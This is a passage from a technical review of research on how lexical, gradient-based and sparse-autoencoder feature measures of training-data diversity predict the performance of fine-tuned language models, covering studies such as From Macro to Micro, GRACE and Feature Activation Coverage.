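None of the selection methods in the NovelSum study targeted word choice, so the negative correlations between its two lexical scores and performance do not rule out lexical measures. *From Macro to Micro* (AAAI 2026) varied word choice deliberately. Li and colleagues built datasets that ranged from repetitive to varied in their topics, tags or tokens, separately for instructions and responses.

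### Six ways to vary a dataset

They collected 117,000 prompts from open datasets and discarded the original responses. One model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, wrote new ones, which was meant to keep quality similar throughout. From this pool they drew datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples, controlling diversity at one of three levels:

- **Topic.** An external embedding model converts each text to a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into topics. A more diverse dataset covers more topics.
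- **Tag.** A language model labels each text with a few tags for its subject and purpose. A more diverse dataset covers more tags.
- **Token.** A more diverse dataset contains more kinds of token from a middle band of frequency, described below.

Each example has two halves to work on, which makes six strategies. For each strategy and size, the researchers usually built seven datasets, ranging from the least diverse the strategy could produce (0 per cent) to the most diverse (100 per cent). The topic strategy relies on external embeddings, so the study also compares lexical diversity with a form of external-embedding diversity.

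Most runs used Llama-2-7B as the student. A judge model compared the student's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, using prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. A score of 50 means the two did equally well. The judge was the same Nemotron model that had written the training responses, so it may have favoured students that imitated it closely. But it and GPT-4 Turbo chose opposite winners in only 8 per cent of comparisons, and the trend for token variety in responses was the same with other judge models.

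### Choosing examples by their tokens

Li and colleagues split the tokens into three bands by how often they occur in the data. Tokens that occur more than 500 times are mostly articles, prepositions, numbers and common word endings. Those that occur fewer than 10 times tend to be names, loanwords or typing errors. Token diversity counts only the middle band, from 10 to 500 occurrences, which carries most of the meaning and includes tokens such as "wrap", "align" and "identical".

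Controlling the number of token types is harder than controlling the number of topics, because a single example contains more than 20 mid-band tokens on average. The selection therefore has two stages. The first repeatedly removes the example with the most token types that occur nowhere else, until the remaining pool contains the desired number of types. The second picks a fixed number of examples from that pool. It begins by covering every remaining type at least once, then scores each candidate $x$ by

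$$s(x)=\sum_{t\in T_x}\frac{1}{c_t+\alpha},$$

where $T_x$ is the set of mid-band tokens in the candidate, $c_t$ is the number of chosen examples that already contain token $t$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Rare tokens add more to the score than common ones.

Response length affects both stages. A long response is more likely to contain a token found nowhere else, so the first stage tends to remove long responses when it builds a low-diversity dataset. The second stage adds up token contributions without dividing by length. With $\alpha=1$, a response with 40 tokens that each occur in nine chosen examples scores 4, while a response with six tokens that each occur in one chosen example scores 3. Datasets with more varied tokens may therefore also have longer responses, which matters for interpreting the results.

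### Varied responses helped, varied instructions did not

For each strategy and size, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores. The table gives the published slope multiplied by 100, which is the change in score that the line predicts between the least and most diverse datasets. For example, a slope of $5.35\times10^{-2}$ becomes 5.35 points.

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
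|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in instructions | 2.37 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Tags in instructions | 4.93 | 3.75 | 2.07 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.45 | −2.83 | −1.80 |
| Topics in responses | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Tags in responses | 3.61 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Tokens in responses | 5.35 | 6.68 | 10.06 |

Token variety in responses had the largest positive effect at every dataset size, and it was the only measure whose effect grew steadily with size. This growth is unexpected, because larger subsets of one pool resemble each other more, which should shrink the effect. Two random subsets of 30,000 from a pool of 117,000 share about a quarter of their examples, compared with less than a tenth for subsets of 10,000.

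These figures measure how much the score changes with diversity, not how reliably diversity predicts it, since points can scatter widely around a steep line. Each strategy also has its own scale from 0 to 100 per cent, so a strategy that can produce very poor datasets at the low end will have a steep line even if it brings no benefit at the high end. But the datasets with the most varied response tokens also produced the best models of any strategy, so poor datasets at the low end don't fully explain the effect.

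The difference between instructions and responses has a plausible explanation in how instruction tuning works. The model reads the instruction $x$, but the loss usually covers only the tokens of the response $y$:

$$\ell=-\sum_t\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

At each position, a training step raises the model's raw score for the token that comes next and lowers the scores of all the others. Training therefore only lowers the score of a token that appears in no response. A narrow vocabulary could make the model avoid useful words, while varied responses would raise the scores of more tokens. Li and colleagues suggest a related reason, that varied tokens reduce overfitting, but they didn't test the mechanism directly.

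They also suggest that varied instruction tokens hurt because a model needs recurring patterns in instructions to learn how to interpret them. Alternatively, the instructions with the most unusual tokens may be odd ones, such as requests with long pasted passages. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Entropy, embedding distance and length

Li and colleagues also computed seven measures on the finished datasets, regardless of the strategy used to build them. This is closer to the four-step test, because only some of the datasets had been built to vary in their tokens. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with the score across all datasets of 10,000 examples.

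| Measure | Instructions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | −0.21 | 0.73 |
| Token entropy | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Compression ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Share of distinct two-token sequences | −0.14 | −0.41 |
| Embedding distance | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| Share of distinct tokens | −0.36 | −0.47 |

Token entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of all tokens in the dataset that are of type $i$. It is high when a dataset uses many tokens fairly evenly. Unlike the selection strategy, it includes the most and least frequent tokens. Its correlation of 0.58 for responses is far above the −0.44 for the average distance between embeddings, so a score based on token counts can beat an embedding-based score on the same datasets. This doesn't show that lexical measures predict results better than external embeddings in general, because the formulas differ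 too, and average pairwise distance has done poorly elsewhere.

The Self-BLEU result is ambiguous. Self-BLEU measures how much each text's word sequences overlap with the others', so a high value means low diversity. Taken literally, a correlation of 0.42 means that more repetitive instructions went with better models. Li and colleagues instead interpret it as agreeing with their finding that a wider range of instruction topics helps, which would make sense only if they had reversed the sign. The literal reading fits the negative results for instruction tokens better. The compression ratio has a similar problem, because Li and colleagues treat a higher ratio of original to compressed size as more diverse, although repetitive text is easier to compress.

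Response length was the best predictor. If each of the six strategies had seven datasets of this size, there were 42 in total, which gives approximate 95 per cent intervals of 0.55 to 0.85 for length and 0.34 to 0.75 for entropy. These intervals overlap, so length may not be the better predictor of the two, but any claim that token variety predicts results has to account for length first.

How much entropy adds depends on how closely it follows length. If $r_{el}$ is the correlation between entropy and length, the correlation between entropy and score that remains after allowing for length is

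$$\frac{0.58-0.73\,r_{el}}{\sqrt{(1-0.73^2)(1-r_{el}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{el}=0.5$, this is 0.36, so entropy would still add some information beyond average length. If $r_{el}$ is about 0.79, it is zero, and entropy would add nothing.

### What the length control shows

To separate the effects of length and token variety, Li and colleagues built another series of 10,000-example datasets in which responses averaged about 500 tokens at every level of diversity. The score rose with token variety much as it had without the control. They conclude that length may be incidental rather than the main cause of the improvement.

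The length control is good evidence for part of this. If variety had helped only by bringing in longer responses, the trend should have disappeared once length was fixed, and it didn't. The run used one strategy, one dataset size and one student model, but it addresses the most obvious objection to the main result.

It doesn't show that length is unimportant, because length didn't vary. Testing that would require datasets with equally varied tokens and different response lengths. There is reason to expect length to matter, at least when a language model is the judge, because choosing the longest responses beat every diversity method on win rate in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Length and token variety could easily both matter, and the correlation of 0.73 may reflect a real effect of length, a judge's bias toward long answers, or both.

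The size of the effect is also hard to compare between the two series. Restricting the pool to responses of similar length changes which datasets are least and most diverse, so 100 per cent may correspond to a different number of token types in each series.

In additional runs, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on datasets with increasingly varied response tokens and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and LiveBench, whose answers can be checked without a judge. More variety improved results on both, so a judge's preference can't be the only explanation. These runs didn't use the length control, however, so longer training responses could still have helped in some other way.

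### The student's tokenizer and ordinary words

The token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, many of them parts of words. In one of the paper's illustrations, "fine-tuning" becomes "fine", "-t" and "uning". When Li and colleagues replaced the student's tokenizer with ordinary word segmentation and built a new series of datasets, the clear positive relationship with performance disappeared.

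They attribute this to the tokenizer dividing text into the same units the model learns from, which word segmentation does not do. If so, this lexical measure is partly student-specific, even though it uses none of the student's hidden states, gradients or learned features. The ranking of two datasets could therefore reverse for a student with a different vocabulary.

Switching from tokens to words also changes which items fall in the band of 10 to 500 occurrences. A tokenizer builds rare words from a limited set of pieces, while word segmentation treats "wrap", "wraps" and "wrapping" as three separate items and gives every name and misspelling its own entry. The failure may therefore show that the band needs adjusting rather than that the student's own tokens are essential.

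Another run partly supports this second reading. Li and colleagues selected data with Llama-2's tokenizer and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large. The results were less stable than with a matching tokenizer, but they still improved with greater variety. Much of the benefit seems to remain after a change of tokenizer, just as NovelSum and G-Vendi kept most of their predictive power when the vectors came from another model.

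With matching tokenizers, the trend also held for Llama-2-70B and was steeper for Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's larger vocabulary made it more sensitive to token variety, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Distinct-5 and generated data

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the one that introduced DCScore, also supports lexical measures. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate training data at seven levels of diversity for two tasks, then measured the diversity with Distinct-5, the share of five-word sequences that are distinct.

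The first task was answering questions about the long texts in NarrativeQA. GPT-4o wrote 30 question-answer pairs for each text, and Zhu and colleagues replaced between 0 and 30 of them with paraphrases, in groups of five wordings of one question. When they replaced all 30, about six different questions remained per text. The second task was completing the five-sentence stories of ROCStories. For this task, they varied the number of topics given to the generator from 20 to 10,000.

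They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights), Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B on around 30,000 examples for each task. They measured performance by the loss on real test data, where lower is better, and did not use a judge.

On both tasks, the loss generally fell as Distinct-5 rose. But models trained on real data always did better than those trained on generated data, even on the story task, where the generated sets had higher Distinct-5 than the real one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the distributions of real and generated stories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and generated data was 2.45 to 3.02 for stories and about 0.01 or less for question answering.

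The divergence for stories was also highest in the most diverse set, but the loss still fell. Among the generated datasets, greater variety seems to have outweighed the growing distance from real stories. However, Distinct-5 ranked the datasets wrongly when generated data was compared with real data. It has the same limit as G-Vendi, which Jung and colleagues recommend only for comparing datasets of similar quality.

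Higher diversity did not always improve results. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of question-answer pairs per text, the smallest model got worse as diversity increased, and Llama-3.2-1B improved at first and then declined. When they added generated questions to a small set of real ones, less diverse generated questions often helped more. More diverse question-answering data also tended to have longer answers, so length is a possible confound here too, even though there was no judge that might favor longer answers.

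The experiment is a fairly easy test for a lexical score because each paraphrased question kept the original answer word for word, and Distinct-5 can detect that repetition. If GPT-4o had also reworded the answers, the score could have stayed high while the information remained just as repetitive. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test whether another diversity score would have tracked the loss more closely.

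### Why the lexical results disagree

The type-token ratio and vocd-D ignore repetition between examples, which partly explains their poor results in the NovelSum study, where the duplicated datasets largely determine the sign of the correlation. Across the nine selections without added duplicates in the summary table for LLaMA-3-8B, the type-token ratio has a Pearson correlation of about 0.86 with performance, calculated from the published averages. Adding the sets of examples farthest from all others lowers the correlation to about 0.5, compared with −0.38 in the full experiment.

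This doesn't establish the type-token ratio as a predictor, but it does mean that the negative result is weak evidence about lexical diversity in realistic datasets. Most of the positive correlation comes from Alpaca and Dolly, which had low ratios and produced much weaker models, perhaps because their responses were worse. Among the five selections from the whole pool in that table, the correlation is practically zero.

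The range of variety was also small in the LLaMA experiment by Yang and colleagues, where average ratios ran from 0.837 to 0.887. Li and colleagues deliberately pushed token variety as low and as high as their pool allowed, which makes any real effect easier to detect. It also favours their measure, much as selecting data with the student's hidden states favoured scores computed from those states.

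Counting across the whole dataset isn't enough, however. For the same responses, the share of distinct tokens correlated with performance at −0.47, and token entropy at 0.58. Length probably explains much of this difference. Suppose one dataset has 1,000 tokens of 500 types, and another has 2,000 tokens of 600 types. The second has a lower share of distinct tokens (0.3 compared with 0.5) but, if every type is equally common, higher entropy (6.40 compared with 6.21). Longer responses thus lower the distinct share even when they add new vocabulary, and in this study longer responses went with better scores.

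The text that a score covers also matters. Token entropy was useful for responses (0.58) but almost useless for instructions (0.04), so a lexical score computed on both together could easily miss the effect. Embedding only the instruction, as Wang and colleagues did with MPNet, leaves out the responses, where token variety helped.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues scored their datasets with loss gradients or the student's hidden states, so we can't tell from their results whether token variety predicts performance better or worse than model-internal diversity. The nearest comparison is in the G-Vendi study, where gradients predicted results on unseen maths benchmarks better than two-word entropy did. That study didn't test token entropy on the responses alone, which would be the stronger lexical measure and takes almost no compute.

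## GRACE: the student's own gradients when data come from different teachers

Jung and colleagues warned that G-Vendi can only compare datasets of similar quality, so they generated all their data with one model. Distillation, where a smaller student model learns from responses written by a teacher model, usually doesn't meet this condition. Two teachers can write the same number of responses to the same prompts and still produce datasets that differ in correctness, style and length. The strongest teacher doesn't always produce the best student, so engineers often have to try several teachers.

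*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a score called GRACE (gradient cross-validation evaluation) for choosing a teacher from a small sample of its responses. The score is specific to the student because it uses the student's own gradients. It only partly measures diversity, because it combines the spread of the gradients with their size, and size has more to do with how well the responses suit the student than with variety.

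### Size and spread in one number

The calculation has five steps:

1. The teacher answers 512 training prompts four times each, about a sixtieth of what it would write for a full training run.
2. The untrained student computes the loss gradient of each response, averaged over its tokens, and a random projection compresses it to 512 numbers.
3. Each gradient is multiplied by the logarithm of the response's length, because averaged gradients shrink at roughly that rate as responses get longer.
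4. The prompts are split into ten parts. For each part, the gradients from the other nine, rescaled to length 1, give a set of main directions $u_j$ and the share $\lambda_j$ of the data along each.
5. The gradients $h$ in the held-out part keep their full length, and each gets the value

$$s(h)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(h\cdot u_j)^2}{\lambda_j+\nu/d}.$$

Here $d$ is 512, and the constant $\nu$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. GRACE is the average of $s(h)$ over all responses, and a lower value should mean a better teacher.

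Panigrahi and colleagues compare GRACE with two simpler scores. G-Norm is the average squared length of the gradients, regardless of direction. It is large when the student would have to change a lot to reproduce the responses, either because their style is unfamiliar or because they are close to random. G-Vendi is the measure from Jung and colleagues, computed here in the student instead of a proxy model.

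An example with ten responses and only two directions, east and north, shows how the three scores relate. It leaves out the split into parts and sets $\nu$ to zero.

| Gradients | G-Vendi (effective number) | G-Norm | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 east, 5 north, all of length 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 east, 1 north, all of length 1 | 1.38 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 east, 5 north, one of length 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 9 east, 1 north, the northern one of length 2 | 1.38 | 1.3 | 5 |

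The first two datasets get the same GRACE score, although one is clearly more diverse. The scores match for any number of directions. If every gradient has length $c$, the average squared component along direction $j$ is $c^2\lambda_j$, and dividing by $\lambda_j$ leaves $c^2$ for each direction, or $c^2d$ in total. Adding $\nu$ makes the more varied dataset score slightly worse. With $\nu/d=0.1$, the first two rows become 1.67 and 1.40.

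Spread matters in the last two rows, where a long gradient is penalized more if it points in a rare direction. The split has a similar effect, because a direction that appears in the held-out part but rarely elsewhere has a tiny share and therefore a large weight. Panigrahi and colleagues describe GRACE as unifying diversity with the fit between teacher and student, but judging by the formula, it is closer to a measure of gradient size that gives more weight to isolated, unusual gradients.

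### What stability has to do with it

The theoretical argument for GRACE starts from a guessing game. One person removes a prompt from the training data and trains the student on the rest. A second person sees the resulting weights and has to guess which prompt is missing. An easy guess means the weights depend heavily on single examples, which suggests memorisation. If guessing is nearly impossible, training is stable, and the student should do about as well on new problems as on the training data.

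Panigrahi and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, GRACE sets an upper limit on how much the weights reveal about the missing prompt. The proof covers a single noisy training step, while a student in the experiments takes thousands. The proof also uses an update rule that is similar, but not identical, to those of the optimisers people use.

The theory also concerns the loss on new data, but across teachers, the trained student's validation loss had a correlation of only 0.15 with its accuracy. GRACE had a correlation of 0.09 with that loss, lower than G-Vendi (0.27) or G-Norm (0.34). Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open why GRACE succeeds.

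### Fifteen teachers

The GRACE experiments used 15 teachers with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Phi families, at eight sampling temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. Each student trained on 16 responses per prompt, including wrong ones. LLaMA-1B, OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B trained on GSM8K problems, and LLaMA-3B on the harder MATH problems. Accuracy is the average over 16 answers to each test question, sampled at temperature 1.0.

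The table gives absolute Spearman correlations with accuracy. It also gives the regret, which is how many percentage points a student loses by learning from the teacher with the best score instead of the teacher that is actually best.

| Student and data | GRACE | G-Norm | G-Vendi | Regret: GRACE | Regret: G-Norm | Regret: G-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1B, GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 14.5 |
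| OLMo-1B, GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2B, GSM8K | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| LLaMA-3B, MATH | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 12.4 |

The paper's baselines for LLaMA-1B are inconsistent. It gives G-Norm a correlation of 0.53 and a regret of 10.8, but one table has 0.44 for G-Norm and 0.56 for G-Vendi in what seems to be the same setting. GRACE leads by a wide margin in every version.

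There are fewer independent cases than datasets, because each teacher produces similar datasets at its eight temperatures. If each teacher counts as one case, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.62 to 0.95 for GRACE's correlation of 0.86, and −0.09 to 0.78 for G-Vendi's 0.44.

Two obvious alternatives to GRACE were weak predictors for LLaMA-1B on GSM8K. The teacher's accuracy had a correlation of 0.11, and the student's initial loss on the teacher's responses had a correlation of 0.44. Methods that compare training gradients with gradients on human-written solutions, including Xia and colleagues' method, also predicted poorly.

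A smaller experiment on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, covers the full list of baselines, again with LLaMA-1B as the student:

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | how often the teacher is right | 0.82 |
| GRACE | size and spread of gradients | 0.56 |
| G-Norm | size of gradients | 0.43 |
| BADGE | volume spanned by full-length gradients | 0.19 |
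| Gradient cosine | agreement in direction between responses to one prompt | 0.19 |
| Student's loss | how poorly the student predicts the responses | 0.14 |
| G-Vendi | spread of gradient directions | 0.11 |
| Determinant | volume spanned by gradients of length 1 | 0.09 |
| Gradient inner product | like gradient cosine, but counting length | 0.09 |
| Average token probability | how well the student predicts single tokens | 0.09 |
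| Average length | tokens per response | 0.06 |

The three scores that depend only on gradient directions (gradient cosine, G-Vendi and the determinant) all have correlations below 0.2. GRACE's correlation is higher, but it is also badly wrong for some teachers here. It scored the Gemma-2B teacher about ten times worse than the Qwen-Math teachers, yet Gemma-2B's students reached 56.4 per cent and Qwen-Math's only 41.0. Gemma models write unusually short responses, which also gives them high G-Norm and GRACE values on GSM8K.

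### Why diversity alone fell behind

G-Vendi's correlation with performance was about 0.9 when all the data came from one generator, but 0.44 to 0.74 on the maths tasks here. When Panigrahi and colleagues used the untrained LLaMA-1B as its own teacher, its responses had the highest G-Vendi, with an entropy of 5.93, or effectively 376 directions out of a possible 512. A student trained on them got 4 per cent of the problems right. Nearly random text produces gradients in nearly random directions, so it gets a high diversity score.

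Sampling temperature causes a milder form of the same problem. G-Vendi tends to rise with temperature throughout the range, while the student's accuracy rises at first and then falls. Even so, when only a given teacher's temperature varied, G-Vendi's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.59, compared with 0.75 for GRACE. Diversity seems to help predict accuracy within one teacher's data, but differences between teachers partly obscure this relationship.

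Correctness isn't the main source of those differences. Removing wrong responses from the training data raised the scores' correlations only slightly, and the students did worse. A solution's style or level of detail may matter more.

Combining size with spread doesn't explain all of GRACE's lead, because G-Norm, which ignores spread, did just as well on MATH. G-Norm also had a higher correlation than GRACE on a mildly altered version of the MATH problems (0.89 against 0.76), while GRACE was ahead on a heavily altered version (0.88 against 0.80). Even on these unfamiliar problems, G-Vendi had the lowest correlations, at 0.59 on the mildly altered version and 0.75 on the heavily altered one.

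How well G-Vendi predicts a student's results also depends on how accuracy is measured. Panigrahi and colleagues' main results average accuracy over 16 answers at temperature 1.0, which rewards students that are consistently right. When they counted a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers was correct, G-Vendi had a correlation of 0.68 with LLaMA-1B's results, slightly above GRACE's 0.64. With a single answer at temperature zero, the correlation was 0.65 for G-Vendi and 0.70 for GRACE. Varied data may teach a student more ways to solve a problem while making its answers less reliable, which would lower G-Vendi's correlation most when accuracy is averaged.

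### Whether the student's own gradients are needed

The paper doesn't compare GRACE with a version computed in another model, so GRACE's success doesn't show that the gradients have to come from the student. The GSM8K results suggest that the best choice of teacher depends little on the student. GRACE selected the same teacher, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for all three students, and each result was within 0.3 points of the best available, so a proxy that favoured this teacher would have done equally well.

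Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested GRACE in a harder setting in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, with five students and 11 teachers that write long chains of reasoning. All the teachers solved the same 5,000 maths problems. GRACE's average Spearman correlation with performance fell to 0.59, barely above G-Norm (0.55) and average response length (0.53), and for the largest student it was only 0.25. A crude quality score that requires no model did better, at 0.65. It is based on response length and how often words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore" appear.

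The best predictor in that study was its own Rank-Surprisal Ratio, with a correlation of 0.86. The ratio isn't a diversity score. It divides the average rank of the response's tokens in the student's predictions by their average surprisal (the negative logarithm of their probability). A low ratio means the tokens are improbable but still among the student's likelier options. The correlation drops to 0.70 if ranks are capped at 50 instead of 100, so tuning may account for part of the 0.86.

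Still, Yang, Lai and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for GRACE. When they computed the ratio in one fixed model, Qwen-3-14B, for all five students, the average correlation fell from 0.856 to 0.785. The student's own predictions helped, but the ratio kept most of its predictive power without them, much as NovelSum and G-Vendi did.

A score that works on one teacher's data can fail on data from several teachers for reasons unrelated to diversity. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) found that choosing the solutions to which the student assigns the highest probability works within a single teacher's data but not with long solutions from several teachers.

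### Filtering for gradient diversity before the data exist

*From Weeks to Hours* uses gradient diversity to decide which problems a teacher should solve in full. Computing gradients for thousands of long solutions would be slow, so the method estimates gradient similarity from losses on the first 1,000 tokens.

The method begins with a brief LoRA training run on about 800 examples to find a few directions (usually four) in which fine-tuning mainly moves the student's weights. It then shifts the weights along each direction to two points. The farther point is where the average loss stops curving upwards, and the nearer one is where the loss has risen half as much. An example's losses at these points form a "signature" of eight numbers. Finally, the method clusters the signatures and takes an equal number of examples from each cluster.

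Losses can be used in place of gradients here because a gradient's component along a direction is the slope of the loss in that direction. If one example's loss rises by 0.4 between two points and another's by 0.1, their gradients must differ somewhere in between. The paper proves an upper limit on how much gradients can differ during training between examples with similar losses at the chosen points. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that most of each gradient lies along the LoRA directions.

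The filter increased the distance between gradients by 35.2 per cent on medical data and 13.8 per cent on maths data, compared with the same number of unfiltered examples from the same source. But these gradients keep their original lengths, so part of the increase could come from longer gradients rather than more varied directions.

No result isolates the diversity filter's effect on accuracy. The full method averaged 57.8 per cent on ten medical benchmarks, and two versions with simpler ways of choosing the measuring points averaged 57.1 and 56.3, but all three used some form of the filter. The method also discards easy problems and draws more examples from difficult sources, so its advantage over other selection methods could come entirely from choosing harder problems.

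*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026), an earlier paper on the same medical benchmarks, comes closest to a separate test. Random selection averaged 55.7 per cent, and selecting for diverse hidden states averaged 56.0. S2L, an older method that clusters examples by how their loss changes during training, reached 56.3. These gains are small, given the reported uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3 points on each figure. The paper's own method reached 58.0, but it favours high-loss examples as well as spreading its choices across clusters.

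## Feature Activation Coverage: counting the learned features a dataset activates

Hidden states and gradients are long lists of numbers, and a single entry rarely means anything to a person. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, translate hidden states into learned features that people can often describe in a few words. They then count how many of the features relevant to a task a dataset activates. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who varied tokens in *From Macro to Micro*.)

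### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of a very large set. Each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden states. The encoder measures how far the hidden state $x$ points along each direction, and the decoder tries to rebuild the state from those measurements:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW),\qquad \hat x=zW^{\top}.$$

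Here $W$ has one column for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are many more features than numbers in $x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Li, Wu and colleagues used a stricter version that keeps only the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

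For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), their activations are 3, 4 and 5. Keeping only the largest gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so a single feature rebuilds the state exactly. If that direction always appears with lists of ingredients, the state means "ingredients, strength 5".

The real autoencoder takes hidden states of 4,096 numbers from the middle layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. It has 65,536 features, of which at most 20 are active for any token. Training it on about 711,000 queries took 4.4 hours on four H100 GPUs. Li, Wu and colleagues represent a whole text by each feature's highest activation across its tokens.

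### From features to a score

Because the features have no labels, the researchers found the ten passages that activate each one most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini summarise what they have in common. The same model then used a written rubric to judge whether each feature was relevant to the task. For instruction following, it marked a feature for phrases that introduce a list as relevant and one for enthusiasm as irrelevant. Two human annotators checked selected features and agreed that 84 to 86 per cent of them were relevant.

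Let $F_R$ be the relevant features that at least one text in a reference set activates, and $F_T$ those that at least one training example activates. Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) is

$$\mathrm{FAC}=\frac{|F_R\cap F_T|}{|F_R|}.$$

(The published formula has only $|F_T|$ on top, which could give a value above 1, but the accompanying text describes the fraction of features covered.)

Suppose the reference set activates four relevant features: numbered lists, ingredient quantities, word limits and table formatting. One training set has 1,000 differently worded examples, but they activate only the first two features, so its FAC is 0.5. Another has two examples, one with a numbered list and a word limit and the other with a table of ingredient quantities. Together they activate all four features, so the set's FAC is 1.

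In practice, the published scores seem to leave out features that the initial data already covered. For toxicity detection, 214 relevant features were active in the reference set but missing from the initial data, and the highest reported FAC, 81.78 per cent, is 175 out of 214. The scores for the other tasks also fit their own counts of missing features. In the example, if the initial data already had numbered lists, the first training set would cover one of the three missing features and score 0.33.

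The default threshold is zero, so a feature counts as covered even if only one example activates it weakly. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers the 81.8 per cent figure to 45.8 per cent. The score also ignores repetition. Adding examples cannot reduce it, and longer texts are more likely to raise it because each token can activate up to 20 more features. Li, Wu and colleagues gave every generation method the same number of examples, which controls for dataset size but not for text length.

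Their theoretical argument for coverage starts from a bound on the gap between a model's error on the target task and its error on the training data:

$$\mathrm{Err}\le 2C\,\Delta_{\mathrm{TV}}(D,D_{\mathrm{gen}})+\text{sampling error}.$$

The first term measures how far the distribution of generated data, $D_{\mathrm{gen}}$, is from that of the target task, $D$, and $C$ is the largest possible loss. Covering the target's features should bring the two distributions closer. But this is an argument for resembling the target rather than for variety as such, and the paper's bound on the sampling error even grows with the entropy of the training set. FAC is therefore closer to facility location, which measures coverage of a pool, than to the Vendi Score, and its pool consists of features chosen for the task.

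### Correlations on four tasks

The main result comes from toxicity detection, where LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct learns to classify user queries as toxic or harmless. The test set has 2,853 real queries, 7.33 per cent of them toxic. Performance is measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, in points. Random guessing would score about 7 and a perfect classifier 100.

| Task | What the data produce | Missing features | Pearson | Spearman |
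|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | a classifier | 214 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reward modelling | a model that scores responses | 312 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Steering: sycophancy | a vector added to hidden states | 5 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Steering: survival instinct | a vector added to hidden states | 7 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Instruction following | an instruction-tuned model | 2,004 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Only the last row concerns instruction tuning, and it has the lowest Pearson correlation but the second-highest Spearman correlation. In the steering task, the researchers use the data to compute a vector that pushes a model toward or away from a behaviour. With five missing features, FAC can take only six values, so the correlation for sycophancy is based on a coarse score.

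The paper doesn't state how many datasets the correlations cover. Li, Wu and colleagues describe the toxicity plot on their project page as a ranking of methods, and they compared eight ways of generating data, including their own. That suggests about eight datasets, or ten if the plot includes two sets of human-annotated data. With eight datasets, the Fisher transformation gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.99 for the Pearson correlation of 0.95 on toxicity, and 0.03 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.72 on instruction following.

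The toxicity results are also bunched together. Five of the eight methods produced classifiers that scored between 49.5 and 52.1, so the correlation depends heavily on the other three, which scored 44.2, 58.8 and 62.6. The highest score came from FAC Synthesis, the researchers' own method, which generates examples to activate missing features. It also had the highest win rate on instruction following, at 21.3 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for the next best method. A dataset built to have a high FAC is a useful test of whether raising the score helps, but including it makes a correlation across only eight methods harder to interpret, because FAC Synthesis may have improved the data in other ways too.

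The eight datasets also come from different generation methods, much as the nine published datasets in Wang and colleagues' study came from different sources. One method rewrites instructions to make them harder, another has a model produce queries from an almost empty prompt, and others try to match a target distribution. The datasets can therefore differ in correctness, style and difficulty as well as coverage. Jung and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using a single generator.

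### Words, syntax and embeddings on the same datasets

An appendix compares FAC with generic diversity measures on toxicity detection. It reports a Pearson correlation of 0.93 for FAC instead of 0.95 and doesn't explain the difference.

| Measure | Pearson correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| FAC | 0.93 |
| Two-word entropy | 0.57 |
| Share of distinct two-word sequences | −0.33 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.58 |
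| Share of distinct pairs of word classes | −0.66 |

The last measure replaces each word with its part of speech, so it reflects variety of sentence structure. Longer sentences correlated with somewhat worse results, while the variety of grammatical relations between words correlated only weakly and unstably with performance. Three embedding measures (total variance, average cosine distance and the entropy of clusters) also had weak and inconsistent correlations.

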